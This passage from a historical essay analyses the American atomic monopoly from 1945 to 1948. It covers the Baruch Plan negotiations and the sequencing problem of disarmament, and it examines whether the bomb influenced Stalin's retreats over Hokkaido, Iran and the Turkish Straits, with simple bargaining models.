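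But better forecasts would probably not have produced an ultimatum. Wolfers assumed in 1946 that the monopoly would end early, asked how the United States could use it in the meantime, and still rejected coercion. The loudest official calls for preventive war came after the Soviet test. In August 1950, shortly before Anderson lost his post, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews said that Americans should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Truman's government still rejected preventive war, even though the end of the monopoly had made the danger more vivid.

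### Whether atomic coercion was ever tried

One could conclude, much as the historian Adam Ulam did, that nobody seriously tried atomic coercion, so it did not fail. This is true of ultimatums. Washington never made Moscow choose between meeting a stated demand and facing a stated atomic punishment, so Moscow's refusals over Romania and Poland cannot show which it would have chosen.

Washington never issued an atomic ultimatum, but it did try implicit pressure. Byrnes tried to use the bomb as unspoken leverage in London and won no concessions. Governments tend not to make threats they expect to fail, so the lack of explicit threats cannot be separated from their likely failure. Americans did not think Poland was worth a war, which is largely why Washington did not threaten to bomb Moscow over it, and also why Moscow would have doubted such a threat.

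A failed ultimatum could also have done lasting harm to the bomb's value as a deterrent, which was a reason not to risk one. If Moscow had refused, Truman would have had to start a war or back down. Backing down over Poland would have given Soviet leaders a reason to doubt that he would use the bomb to defend France, and NSC 30 sought to avoid that doubt.

Still, an ultimatum might have worked better than one would expect from the low p of these years. A president who set a public deadline would have staked his reputation on it, so Soviet leaders would have raised their estimate of p. In the first invented example of an enormous but doubtful threat, p had to rise only from 4 percent to just over 10 percent for the threat to work. Stalin was privately anxious about the bomb, and Churchill may have been right that Stalin would have retreated.

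But Churchill's demand would have cost Stalin the part of Germany his army had conquered, and by Stalin's own reasoning, giving it up would have invited further demands for Poland and Romania. He would more likely than not have refused. A narrower demand, with a believable promise to stop there, would have had a better chance, but none of the advocates proposed one.

Most of the restraints on p came from the American government's own politics and alliances. A ruler who did not answer to voters, had no exposed allies and felt none of Truman's revulsion at using the bomb could have made a more believable threat with the same fifty bombs.

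## The Baruch Plan and the failure of international control

While Churchill and Russell wanted to use the monopoly as a threat, Truman's government was offering to give it up. In June 1946 it proposed to the UNAEC, the commission that Byrnes and Molotov had agreed on in Moscow in December 1945, that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy in every country. The United States would then dispose of its bombs. The commission gave up after almost two years of talks. An offer like this has to be as believable as a threat, because each side must expect the other to keep its part of the bargain even after getting what it wanted.

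### An international owner for the dangerous plants

Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. He gave the detailed work to five consultants, including Oppenheimer. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who then ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. In March 1946, after about seven weeks, they finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

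The consultants began by looking for an inspection system that would make a ban on bombs safe, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. Producing material for power stations involves much of the same work as producing material for bombs, so inspectors would have to catch diversions from a legal industry. Guarding a single diffusion plant, which separates the uranium a bomb needs from ordinary uranium, would take about 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, without regard to rank, in countries that resented their presence. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able scientists would take such dreary work, and inspectors who fell behind the science would not recognize a new kind of plant. Suspicion would also reinforce itself, because a government that feared others were cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

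The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that no nation should own dangerous atomic materials or facilities. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium, run the plants that could make bomb material, and do any research on atomic explosives. Nations could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors, under license. An inspector would no longer have to judge what a national separation plant was for, because having one at all would be a violation. This system was possible because, as far as anybody knew, no chain reaction could start without uranium.

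The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations. It could not defend them against the host country, and the consultants thought a UN guard would be little more than a token. They relied instead on the balance created by spreading the plants. If a government seized those on its soil, everyone would have clear warning, and other countries would have similar plants on their own soil.

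That warning might have been short. Baruch later estimated that another country would need perhaps several years to build a bomb from scratch, but that a country that seized a working plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. International control would therefore have replaced a long, secret Soviet effort with the possibility of a shorter one that other countries could see. The consultants also hoped that nations could safely use "denatured" material, treated so that it could not be used in a bomb. This is not technically possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode for people working on AI governance.

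The last part of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report covers the transition to international control. The Authority would start with a geological survey and control of raw materials. American plants, know-how and bombs would come under its control later, on a schedule the nations would negotiate. The United States would have to explain some secret theory at the start, which Acheson's committee estimated might save a capable rival as much as a year on a five-year program. It would give up little else early on and would not have to stop making bombs immediately. If the plan collapsed midway, Barnard and colleagues wrote, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons." They meant to reassure Americans, but the State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read it too.

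### Baruch's changes

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, and he trusted Baruch to defend American interests.

Baruch spoke on 14 June 1946, at the commission's first meeting. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and its monopoly of dangerous activities, though he left more of the mining and refining to private firms under license. His main additions concerned punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties, as certain and immediate as possible, for offenses such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto these penalties,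 and Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. He thought there would be no time for a long debate, because a bomb might follow a seizure by perhaps only twelve months.

Baruch also settled the question of timing, which the consultants had left open. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full know-how only once the system of control was working and the punishments were in place. Even then, American participation would be subject to the country's constitutional processes, so the Senate could still refuse the treaty.

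Baruch did not explain who would punish a great power, or with what. The United States would by then have disposed of its bombs, and the Soviet Union, the offender it had most in mind, had the largest army in Europe. General Andrew McNaughton of Canada told the other delegates that sanctions against a great power would mean war, whether that power resisted by force or by casting a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the veto probably had no strategic value. It still mattered to Moscow, which had made it a condition of joining the United Nations. Of the eleven other members of the UNAEC, only Poland reliably took the Soviet side, and without a veto a similar majority in another body could have declared the Soviet Union guilty and authorized a war against it.

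### Gromyko's counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, now the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft convention. Countries that signed would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons. They would destroy all stocks within three months of the convention taking effect, and within six months pass national laws to punish violators.

Only the United States had atomic weapons to destroy under the Soviet draft, which included no international inspection and would in effect have left each government to police itself. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who advised the French delegation, later wrote in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that the draft amounted to unilateral American disarmament. The sociologist Edward Shils thought the Soviet delegates had arrived almost unprepared. In *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, written as the talks were ending, he describes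 them as demanding that the United States give up its one bargaining instrument and offering nothing in return.

Shils also recalls some early optimism. Gromyko had suggested a committee to work out systems of control and sanctions, and his early objections were mostly to losing the veto, a demand the Americans might have dropped in exchange for the rest of their plan. On 24 July Gromyko ended these hopes by saying that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in separate parts." A week later, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, he told the control committee that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

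### The tests at Bikini

That July, the United States exploded two of its few atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll to test their effect on warships. The first test took place on 1 July, about two weeks after Baruch's speech. The second took place on 25 July local time, which was still 24 July in New York, the day Gromyko rejected the American plan. The armed services had been preparing the tests since the winter, and they invited foreign observers, including two from the Soviet Union. After the first explosion, a *Pravda* commentator wrote that it had undermined belief in American talk of disarmament.

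The United States broke no promise by holding the tests, because Baruch had not offered to stop anything until control was working. The tests probably did not change the Soviet answer either, since Gromyko had demanded American disarmament before the first test. But postponing them was one of the few concessions the United States could have made early and taken back. It would have lost little by waiting, and it could have held the tests later if the talks failed.

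### From the vote to the deadlock

In the autumn, all the commission's scientists, including the Soviet ones, agreed that control was technically feasible, but their governments were still far from agreement. On 22 October, when the delegates discussed a survey of the world's uranium, the Soviet side suggested that each country could survey its own.

Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers, thought this was a mistake. In a letter of 12 October, quoted in Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center), he complained to Molotov and Beria of a "passive defense" that made Moscow look opposed to any verification. The Soviet line then shifted. Stalin told an American journalist on 28 October that strict international control was necessary, and on 9 November he approved Molotov's proposal to call for permanent inspection bodies under the Security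 Council.

The Americans suspected that Molotov's move to tie atomic weapons to general disarmament was a trap. They feared that it would delay a control system for years while a census of armaments exposed the size of their stockpile. Baruch therefore pressed for a decision. Gromyko informed Moscow that a resolution of 13 November required the commission to report to the Security Council by 31 December (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). Several friendly delegates wanted Baruch to compromise on the veto. Sir Alexander Cadogan of Britain, who seldom disagreed with the Americans, said he had hoped that different wording might have brought a unanimous vote.

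The commission adopted the report, which included Baruch's principles, on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (OSTI's *international control*, an official American history, dates the vote to 31 December.) The Soviet Union did not need to vote against the plan, because it could veto it in the Security Council. Baruch resigned soon afterwards.

Governments were already acting as if the plan would fail. The Soviet Union had started its first reactor six days before the vote. In January 1947 Britain, which had voted for the plan, secretly decided to make its own bombs. An American law of July 1946 had ended the two countries' wartime atomic cooperation. By March, Oppenheimer, whose ideas had shaped the original report, was recommending that the United States break off the talks because he thought the Soviet leaders would never give up their secrecy.

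The talks continued anyway, and the Soviet position wavered. On 18 February 1947 Gromyko proposed twelve amendments, one of which implied that an international body could manage existing atomic plants. On 5 March he denounced international management as "thoroughly vicious" and a cover for American control of the Soviet economy. Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* reports that in the same speech he demanded the destruction of the American stockpile before anyone signed a control treaty. Shils suspected that Moscow had sent new instructions between the two dates.

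The Soviet Union made its most serious offer on 11 June 1947, when Gromyko proposed an International Control Commission with its own inspectors. They would visit mines and atomic plants periodically, check their accounts and investigate suspected violations. Each country would keep control of its own plants, and the Security Council, with its veto, would decide on any punishment. Goldschmidt considers this a real concession and compares it to the system the world adopted two decades later under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

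But it was also the kind of system that Barnard and colleagues had rejected. When the British asked for details, Gromyko answered that inspectors would normally visit only plants that governments had declared. Inspectors could ask for a special investigation if they had grounds for suspicion, but Shils doubted that visits to declared plants would give them grounds to suspect a hidden one. He also blamed the majority for missing an opening in August, when Gromyko showed some interest in national quotas for atomic activities but they were too exasperated to pursue it.

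On 17 May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the commission reported an impasse. The UN Security Council took up the report on 16 June at its *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). When the debate resumed, the Ukrainian delegate, speaking for the Soviet side, objected to the American proposal to suspend the commission's work. That autumn the Soviet Union offered to let a ban and a control system take effect at the same time, instead of insisting that the ban come first. The compromise was less fair than it sounded, because the United States could have destroyed its bombs in a few weeks, while an inspection service would have taken years to build.

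### Who would have to go first

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs. Even if both had meant it, they would have struggled to achieve it, because each had to give up something it could not easily recover before it could be sure the other would do its part. The table follows the order in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and Baruch's speech, though the exact schedule was open to negotiation.

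| Stage | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | Position if the plan collapses here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talks and treaty | Some secret theory | Nothing physical | The Americans keep their bombs and plants. The Soviet program may be up to a year ahead of where it would have been. |
| Survey and control of uranium | Free use of its uranium | Free use of its uranium, and the secrecy of its territory | The Americans keep their bombs and plants and know far more about Soviet sites. The Soviets have no bomb and a program that is no longer hidden. |
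| Plants | Ownership of its plants, and most of its know-how | The right to build its own plants | The Americans can take back the plants on their soil and still have bombs. The Soviets can seize any plant on theirs and might have a bomb in a year. |
| Bombs | Its bombs and their design | Nothing more | Both can seize plants and race. The Americans have more experience. |

The survey was the dangerous stage for Moscow. American planners had poor intelligence on Soviet targets, including the atomic plants, and foreign surveyors with a right to go anywhere would have filled many of the gaps. If Washington had then found a reason to stop, it would have kept its bombs and known more about where to use them. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could have quit partway and lost little. The March report already had the same order of stages, though Zaidi and Dafoe present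 the veto as a feature of Baruch's plan.

Gromyko's proposed sequence shifted the risk to the United States. Three months after his convention took effect, the United States would have had no bombs, the Red Army would still have been in Central Europe, and nobody could have checked whether Soviet scientists had stopped work. Because the draft did not close the plants, the United States could have replaced the nine bombs it had in mid-1946 within one to two years at the production rates of 1946 and 1947. It might have taken much less time, because, as Shils points out, the Soviet delegates never specified what destroying a bomb meant. If it meant scrapping only the casing and mechanism, the Americans could have kept the uranium and plutonium, which were the hard part to make, so the convention would have been safer for them but almost useless to the Soviet Union.

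A small inequality shows how much trust the first move requires. Let G be what a side gains if both carry out the plan, and L what it loses if it makes its concession and the other side then stops, both compared with having no agreement. Let q be the chance, in its eyes, that the other side will finish. Going first makes sense only if

q × G > (1 − q) × L

which is the same as q > L / (G + L). With invented values of 30 for G and 90 for L, q has to be above 75 percent. Neither government trusted the other anywhere near that much in 1946.

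Once the side that goes second has the other's concession, it can finish the plan and gain 30, or stop and keep both what it received and what it promised to give. If stopping is worth 50, it will stop. The side going first can work this out and will put q close to zero, however sincere the other's delegates seem. Even if Truman was sincere, he could not have bound the president or the Senate that would have to dispose of the bombs several years later. Stalin did not face elections, but he could have continued a secret program whatever he had signed.

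The usual remedy is to divide the exchange into small steps and stop if the other side fails to match one. Splitting the single concession into ten equal steps would reduce the amount at risk in each from 90 to 9, and the trust needed to begin would fall to 9 / (30 + 9), or about 23 percent. The General Assembly seems to have intended something like this when it told the commission to work in stages, each of which would build confidence for the next.

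But the two sides could not easily trade these things in small steps. Once surveyors had seen a Soviet plant, Moscow could not make its location secret again, and a survey of half the country would give no protection against a plant in the other half. The United States could more easily have given up its bombs one at a time, but the first few would have done little for Soviet security. If it had given up four of its nine bombs, it could still have attacked Moscow with the other five. Stalin would have gained real safety only when the last few were given up, and only if he knew that no others remained.

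Goldschmidt thinks this could have been done, because the stockpile was too small for the Americans to hide a significant number of bombs. But he puts the mid-1948 stockpile at about two dozen, and the Department of Energy later put it at fifty. If a well-informed participant, writing nearly forty years later, could be wrong by half, Soviet inspectors might have missed five bombs.

### Why the offer failed

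Dropping Baruch's veto clause would not have resolved the other Soviet objections, though his terms get much of the blame for the plan's failure. Even the consultants' plan, presented unchanged, would have opened Soviet territory first and left the surrender of American bombs until last. When Gromyko attacked the plan in March 1947, he objected to international management and the order of disarmament as well as the veto clause. The fight over the veto did take up months that the delegates might have used better, and Baruch's insistence on the clause irritated countries that supported him. A more tactful negotiator might have won a unanimous vote on a vague report, which would have postponed the disagreement.

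Stalin's determination to have a bomb was a much larger obstacle. He did not slow the crash program during the talks. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and Holloway quotes him as adding that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. That leaves only a little room for the view that a more convincing American offer might have worked. The United States was asking Stalin to accept permanent limits and foreign inspectors in return for ending an American advantage that he thought he could end himself within a few years.

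His cables from late 1946 show that he followed the negotiations closely, which weakens Shils's impression of a government that had not thought the matter through, but they do not show that he wanted an agreement. Holloway thinks it made sense for Stalin to criticize the American plan and offer a coherent alternative even if he expected nothing to come of it, because this would help keep Washington from gaining politically from its monopoly.

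Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost any hope it once had and kept negotiating for propaganda. That may be too harsh on some of those involved. Goldschmidt remembers Western experts who were fully converted to international ownership and spent many sessions on whether the Authority should own uranium still in the ground, though he adds that most of their governments still needed convincing. Washington was relying on the bomb to make up for the troops it had brought home from Europe, and Congress might well have balked at the plan's final stage. The plan never got that far because Moscow refused the earlier stages.

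Soviet secrecy made all of this harder to overcome. The Soviet Union could not stop American bombers, so secrecy was a military asset, and opening up would have increased D, the damage an atomic attack could do, before it reduced the number of bombs. Secrecy also meant that Washington could not trust a Soviet promise to disarm. A Soviet leader who really was willing to go without the bomb could have proved it only by admitting the inspectors, which would have exposed him to an opponent that still had bombs.

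Zaidi and Dafoe judge that several causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail. Stalin's resolve and the order of moves each seem sufficient, but the veto probably was not. American doubts are harder to classify, since they might have softened if the Soviet Union had opened its territory.

The physicist Niels Bohr had been warning Western leaders of an atomic arms race since 1944. On the day the commission reported its impasse, he finished a memorandum for the US Secretary of State urging the countries that had pioneered atomic energy to take the initiative toward "openness on a mutual basis." Openness would have been less risky for the United States than for the Soviet Union, because American cities and factories were already on public maps and no Soviet bomber could carry out a sustained attack on them.

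## Where Moscow held back and where it did not, 1945–1948

Stalin refused to bargain away Romania or the Soviet bomb program. But he canceled a landing on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, withdrew his troops from northern Iran and stopped pressing Turkey for a role in defending its Straits. If the bomb caused these retreats, the monopoly achieved more than the record in Eastern Europe suggests. Truman came to believe that he had secured the withdrawal from Iran with a threat.

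### Hokkaido

Truman had sent Stalin General Order No. 1, which specified whose forces would accept the Japanese surrender in each area. On 16 August, ten days after Hiroshima, Stalin (1945), in *Draft Message from Joseph Stalin to Harry S. Truman*, asked to add all of the Kurile Islands and the northern half of Hokkaido to the area where Soviet forces would accept it. The Allies had promised him the Kuriles at Yalta, but not northern Hokkaido. He said that Japan had occupied the Soviet Far East after the First World War, and that Russian opinion would take offense if Soviet troops had no zone in Japan proper.

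Stalin's commanders began preparing before an answer came. An order of 18 August in the Wilson Center Digital Archive required Soviet forces to occupy northern Hokkaido and the southern Kuriles by 1 September with two rifle divisions. Admiral Ivan Yumashev of the Pacific Fleet planned to put the first two regiments ashore early on 24 August.

In *Translation of Message from Harry S. Truman to Joseph Stalin*, Truman (1945) conceded the Kuriles, where he asked for an American air base, but said that Japanese forces on all the main islands, including Hokkaido, would surrender to MacArthur. He made no threat and did not mention the bomb.

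On 22 August Marshal Aleksandr Vasilevsky, the Soviet commander in the Far East, told the navy to hold off on the Hokkaido landing until it received special instructions (*Order by Aleksandr Vasilevsky to Nikolai Kuznetsov and Ivan Yumashev*, 1945). In a reply to Truman dated the same day, Stalin complained that he "did not expect such an answer" about Hokkaido. He also flatly refused the air base, writing that countries usually made such demands of a defeated state or of an ally that could not defend itself (*Cable from Vyacheslav Molotov to Soviet Ambassador in the United States*, 1945). On 27 August, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the Soviet military forbade sending any ship or plane toward Hokkaido, to avoid "conflicts and misunderstandings with the allies".

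On the same day, Stalin gave up an island he did not hold and refused to share islands his troops were taking. He faced the American atomic bomb in both disputes.

Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, thinks the bomb did not cause Stalin to back down over Hokkaido. The island lay outside the Yalta agreement, and breaking that agreement would have put at risk what Stalin had gained from it, including the Kuriles and southern Sakhalin. Stalin also still hoped to cooperate with Washington. Radchenko points out that only weeks later Stalin was urging Molotov to stand firm in London, which would be odd if Hiroshima had just frightened him into retreating.

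That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a landing was more likely to start a war than a refusal at a conference. Stalin also had practical reasons to hesitate. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the plan assigned six transport ships to the main forces of a rifle division. Radchenko thinks the defeated Japanese would hardly have resisted, but Stalin would have had to supply the troops by sea despite American objections and a much stronger American navy.

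The bomb probably had more effect on Truman's answer. Earlier in 1945 the US War Department had considered letting Soviet forces occupy Hokkaido and even part of Honshu, Japan's largest island. Radchenko believes Hiroshima gave Truman the confidence to refuse. The bomb also helped end the war before Truman needed much Soviet help, so he had less reason to make concessions in return.

Stalin lost fairly little by retreating, since he had made the request in a secret message and few people could see him back down. But Radchenko thinks Truman probably took the episode as proof that Stalin would yield if pressed. Such a belief would have encouraged further demands, the harm represented by R in the simple model. Stalin later seems to have regretted his caution. When Yumashev told him in 1947 that he had wanted to telephone and insist on the landing, Stalin replied that he would have rewarded Yumashev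 for success and punished him for failure.

### Iran

Soviet troops were already in northern Iran, so the American demand that they leave required compellence. During the war the Allies had used Iran as a supply route to the Soviet Union. A treaty of January 1942 obliged them to leave within six months of the war's end, which meant by 2 March 1946. The Soviet troops stayed past the deadline to protect Ja'far Pishevari's separatist government in the province of Azerbaijan.

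Iran took its case to the new United Nations. On 6 March the American embassy in Moscow delivered a note from Byrnes, which said that the United States could not "remain indifferent" and expressed "the earnest hope" that the Soviet Union would withdraw at once, but named no penalty. On 24 March Moscow announced that it would withdraw, and its troops were gone by early May.

Stalin (1946), in *Joseph V. Stalin to Ja'far Pishevari*, tried to mollify Pishevari, who felt betrayed. Stalin said the British and Americans had been asking why their own troops should leave places such as Egypt, Greece and China if Soviet troops could stay in Iran, and that withdrawing had taken this argument away from them. He also told Pishevari that a revolutionary movement had to "run ahead" of its minimum demands to frighten the government into concessions. Stalin did not mention the bomb, but he would hardly have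 told a disappointed client that he had left out of fear of the Americans.

He also expected to be paid. The Wilson Center Digital Archive describes a Soviet-Iranian agreement of April 1946 that exchanged withdrawal for oil concessions. A side payment of this kind, S, makes it easier for the target of a demand to yield, and changes the condition in the model to

p × D > V + R − S

Suppose Stalin valued the occupation at 20, expected to lose 10 from further demands and valued the oil at 25. He would have left if he expected to lose more than 5 by staying. A quarrel at the United Nations might have done him that much harm, even with no chance of an atomic attack.

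The oil agreement cannot explain why Stalin kept his army out of Iran afterwards. Iranian government troops retook Azerbaijan in December 1946, and Iran later went back on the agreement. Stalin could have treated either as grounds for sending his army back, but that would have meant starting an invasion rather than prolonging an occupation, with a greater risk of war with the West. If the bomb restrained him in Iran at all, it more likely did so at this stage than in March 1946.

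Historians still disagree about the withdrawal. *US and the Crisis of Azarbaijan, 1945–1947* (Nemati and Faizee, 2016) credits the United States with rallying international support for Iran, while *Revisiting the Iranian Crisis of 1946* (Fawcett, 2014) says the main governments' motives still need study. American pressure and the promise of oil both seem to have helped, and the withdrawal can be explained without assuming an atomic threat.

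### Truman's ultimatum

On 24 April 1952 Truman told reporters that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum to leave Iran by a certain day, or "we would put some more people in there." He was defending his seizure of the steel industry and arguing that the country needed to rearm, so a story about the benefits of a mobilized army helped his case. He dated the ultimatum to 1945, before the Potsdam conference, until his press secretary doubted the date. Later that day a White House spokesman explained that there had been no formal ultimatum, only the note of 6 March 1946. The Truman Library (1952) prints this correction beneath the transcript.

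Truman went on telling the story, and it changed. Thorpe (1978), in *Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis*, collected the versions:

- In his memoirs of 1956, Truman wrote that after the note of 6 March he told Byrnes to send Stalin "a blunt message".
- In 1957 he wrote that he had made sure Stalin knew he had ordered American land, sea and air forces to prepare to move.
- In 1960 he told reporters that Averell Harriman, the departing ambassador, had been supposed to deliver the message in person.

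Harriman could not remember any such message and said he had been on his way home at the time. George Kennan, who was running the Moscow embassy, did not remember it either. In 1969 the State Department's historians reported finding no record of an ultimatum in their department's files or the Defense Department's. Several of the most senior State Department officials of 1946 could not confirm one.

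The bomb appears only in a version that Senator Henry Jackson told during a later crisis over Iran. According to Time, Jackson said Truman had told him of summoning Gromyko and giving the Soviet troops 48 hours to leave, or "We're going to drop it on you." In this account the troops moved within 24 hours, but the actual withdrawal took weeks. In the versions Truman gave in public, he threatened only conventional forces.

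Thorpe concludes that the ultimatum is a myth, and he is almost certainly right. He allows that Truman may have misremembered a troop alert as a message to Stalin, since the White House said in 1952 that three American divisions in Austria had gone on alert during the crisis. It would be strange if neither the men in charge of delivering a threat of war nor their superiors remembered it, even if it was made privately and left no trace in American files.

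### The Turkish Straits

Under a 1936 treaty, Turkey controlled the Straits, which connect the Black Sea to the Mediterranean. In the standard account, Moscow demanded military bases there in 1945, along with the border region of Kars and Ardahan. *Devising a Foundational Myth for Turkish Foreign Policy* disputes that account, arguing that it supported Turkey's turn toward the West. Whether Molotov was making a demand or setting a condition for an alliance, Turkey controlled the territory in question and Soviet troops did not occupy it.

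On 7 August 1946 the Soviet government sent Turkey a note asking to revise the treaty, and moved modest forces in the region. The second American atomic test at Bikini, two weeks earlier, had not deterred Moscow from asking. Turkey refused, with American and British support, and after a short exchange of notes Stalin dropped the matter.

The United States supported Turkey without publicly threatening to use atomic weapons. Stalin may still have thought of the bomb, since an attack on Turkey could have led to war with Britain and the United States, and his agents had obtained some of their war plans. But even without the bomb, an attack would have meant fighting the Turkish army for the Straits and risking war with two naval powers. He may also never have intended to attack. If he only wanted to find out whether Turkey would give in to pressure, he learned that from its refusal.

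Stalin was similarly careful in Greece. He advised the Greek Communists against a conflict with the monarchy in 1945, and when they sent a delegation to Moscow in 1946, neither he nor Molotov received it. This caution predated the bomb, since he had also stood aside when British troops fought Greek Communists in Athens in December 1944.

### Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia

Truman at first saw Iran and Poland as the same kind of problem. In a letter to Byrnes just after the Moscow conference, he complained that at Potsdam the Americans had faced "an accomplished fact" in Poland and had almost been forced to accept the new borders (Truman Library). Byrnes, he added, had then met "another accomplished fact in Iran." Soviet troops left Iran within months, while Communist control of Poland kept growing.

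The Polish government held an election in January 1947, after arresting opponents and striking opposition candidates from the ballot. It announced that its bloc had won about 80 percent of the vote. The United States protested that the election violated the promises made at Yalta. Stanisław Mikołajczyk, the leader of the main opposition party, fled the country that October.

Hungary had a much freer election in November 1945, in which the Smallholders' Party won a majority and the Communists only 17 percent. With Soviet troops in the country, the Communists then broke up the Smallholders' Party. Soviet authorities arrested its general secretary, Béla Kovács, in February 1947, and in May the Communists forced Prime Minister Ferenc Nagy to resign while he was in Switzerland. American protests did not reverse either step.

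In Czechoslovakia the Communists won 38 percent of the vote in a free election in 1946 and led a coalition government. In February 1948 most of the non-Communist ministers resigned in a dispute over Communist control of the police. President Edvard Beneš, facing mass demonstrations and an armed workers' militia, accepted a new Communist-dominated government. The American, British and French governments condemned the takeover, but the new government stayed in power.

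An atomic threat would have been poorly suited to stopping the takeovers in Poland and Hungary. They proceeded through arrests, resignations and false vote counts, and no single step was large enough to make a threat to bomb Moscow believable. Local Communists also carried out many of these steps, so Stalin could deny responsibility. By the time the outcome was clear, Washington would have had to demand that he reverse it.

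### Possession, value and the bomb

| Case | Soviet troops in possession | Value to Moscow | Nuclear signal | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hokkaido, 1945 | No | Moderate: access to the Pacific and a say in Japan | None stated, two weeks after Nagasaki | Stalin cancels the landing |
| Iran, 1946 | Yes, in the north | Moderate: oil and influence | None on record | Troops leave in return for a promise of oil |
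| Turkish Straits, 1946 | No | Moderate to high: the exit from the Black Sea | None stated, soon after the Bikini tests | Moscow drops its request |
| Poland, 1945–1947 | Yes | Very high: the invasion route from Germany | None | Communist rule |
| Hungary, 1945–1947 | Yes | High: a neighbor that had fought beside Germany | None | Communist rule |
| Czechoslovakia, 1948 | No, they left in late 1945 | High: next to the American zone of Germany, with uranium mines | None | Communist rule |

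Whether Soviet troops already held a place predicts four of the six outcomes. It fails for Iran, where Stalin withdrew his troops, and for Czechoslovakia, where the Communists took power more than two years after the Soviet army had left. How much Stalin valued a place, V in the model, predicts the outcomes better. He got his way in the places that mattered most to him and accepted losses in those that mattered less.

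The ratings of value are open to argument, though, because it is easy to infer what Stalin valued from what he kept. The Straits, for example, could be rated as highly as Hungary, since Russian governments had wanted control of them since the time of the tsars. If so, Stalin's restraint there makes sense only because he had neither an army nor a strong local party in place, whereas in Czechoslovakia he had the party. A rule that combines high value with local control, through troops or a party, fits all six cases.

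The American monopoly existed in every case, so it cannot alone explain why the outcomes differed. Nuclear signals cannot explain it either, since there is no good evidence of an explicit one in any of the cases. The bomb could still have influenced where Stalin chose to stop. Avey argues in *Tempting Fate* that a state without nuclear weapons avoids actions that would make a nuclear strike worthwhile for its opponent. A state with a powerful army has to be especially careful, because the more it endangers the opponent, the more the opponent stands to gain from using the bomb. Stalin would have had to start a fight to take the Straits, while the Americans would have had to start one to free Poland. On Avey's reasoning, the bomb made seizing the Straits riskier for Stalin than keeping Poland.

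This may be right, but American conventional power could have had the same effect. In the press conference at which he told the Iran story, Truman also boasted of sending the Mediterranean Fleet into the Adriatic and ordering three divisions to northern Italy to keep Yugoslavia, then a Communist ally of Moscow, from taking Trieste. The White House dated the Yugoslav withdrawal from around the city to 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test. The comparison is imperfect, because Yugoslavia was much weaker than the Soviet Union and the American army had not yet gone home. Still, it shows that a retreat during the monopoly was not necessarily a response to the bomb.

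Six cases are too few to settle the question. Labeling three of them "yes" and three "no" at random would match the outcomes perfectly one time in twenty. A historian who tried five unrelated explanations of this kind would have about a 23 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck. The rule about value and local control is more plausible than a random label, but it was fitted after the fact. The cases are also not independent, since Stalin made the Soviet decisions in all of them, and his policies in Poland and Hungary were part of the same effort to secure his western border.

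## Germany and the Berlin blockade

Stalin cared more about Germany than about any other country in dispute, and Soviet and American armed forces first confronted each other directly there. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the last rail and water routes between western Germany and the western sectors of Berlin. It had no atomic bomb and would not test one for another fourteen months. The blockade lasted until May 1949, but Soviet forces barely interfered with the airlift that was defeating it.

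### Why Germany came first

During the war Stalin told Churchill that Germany might recover and start another war fairly soon. To prevent this, his former foreign minister Maxim Litvinov wanted to break the country into seven parts, and the Soviet diplomat Ivan Maisky wanted to keep it militarily weak. But in June 1945 Stalin told the German Communists to work for a united country, and in 1946 he pushed them to merge with the Social Democrats of the Soviet zone to form the Socialist Unity Party. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, he might have given up the eastern zone, but only in exchange for a Germany completely detached from the West.

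By 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan expected Moscow to oppose a united, independent Germany because it would disrupt Communist rule in Eastern Europe. He thought the Soviet leaders would rather keep the eastern zone, where they were at least safe. They most feared a western German state allied with the United States. In the simple model, V, the value of what Moscow stood to lose, was higher in Germany than in Iran or the Turkish Straits.

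### From the Marshall Plan to the blockade

In June 1947 Marshall announced the European Recovery Program, or Marshall Plan, to revive the economies of Western Europe. Moscow considered letting its satellites take part, then forbade it. In October Andrei Smirnov, a Foreign Ministry official, warned that the plan was a "real threat" to bring western Germany, with all its resources, into an American bloc, rather than just propaganda.

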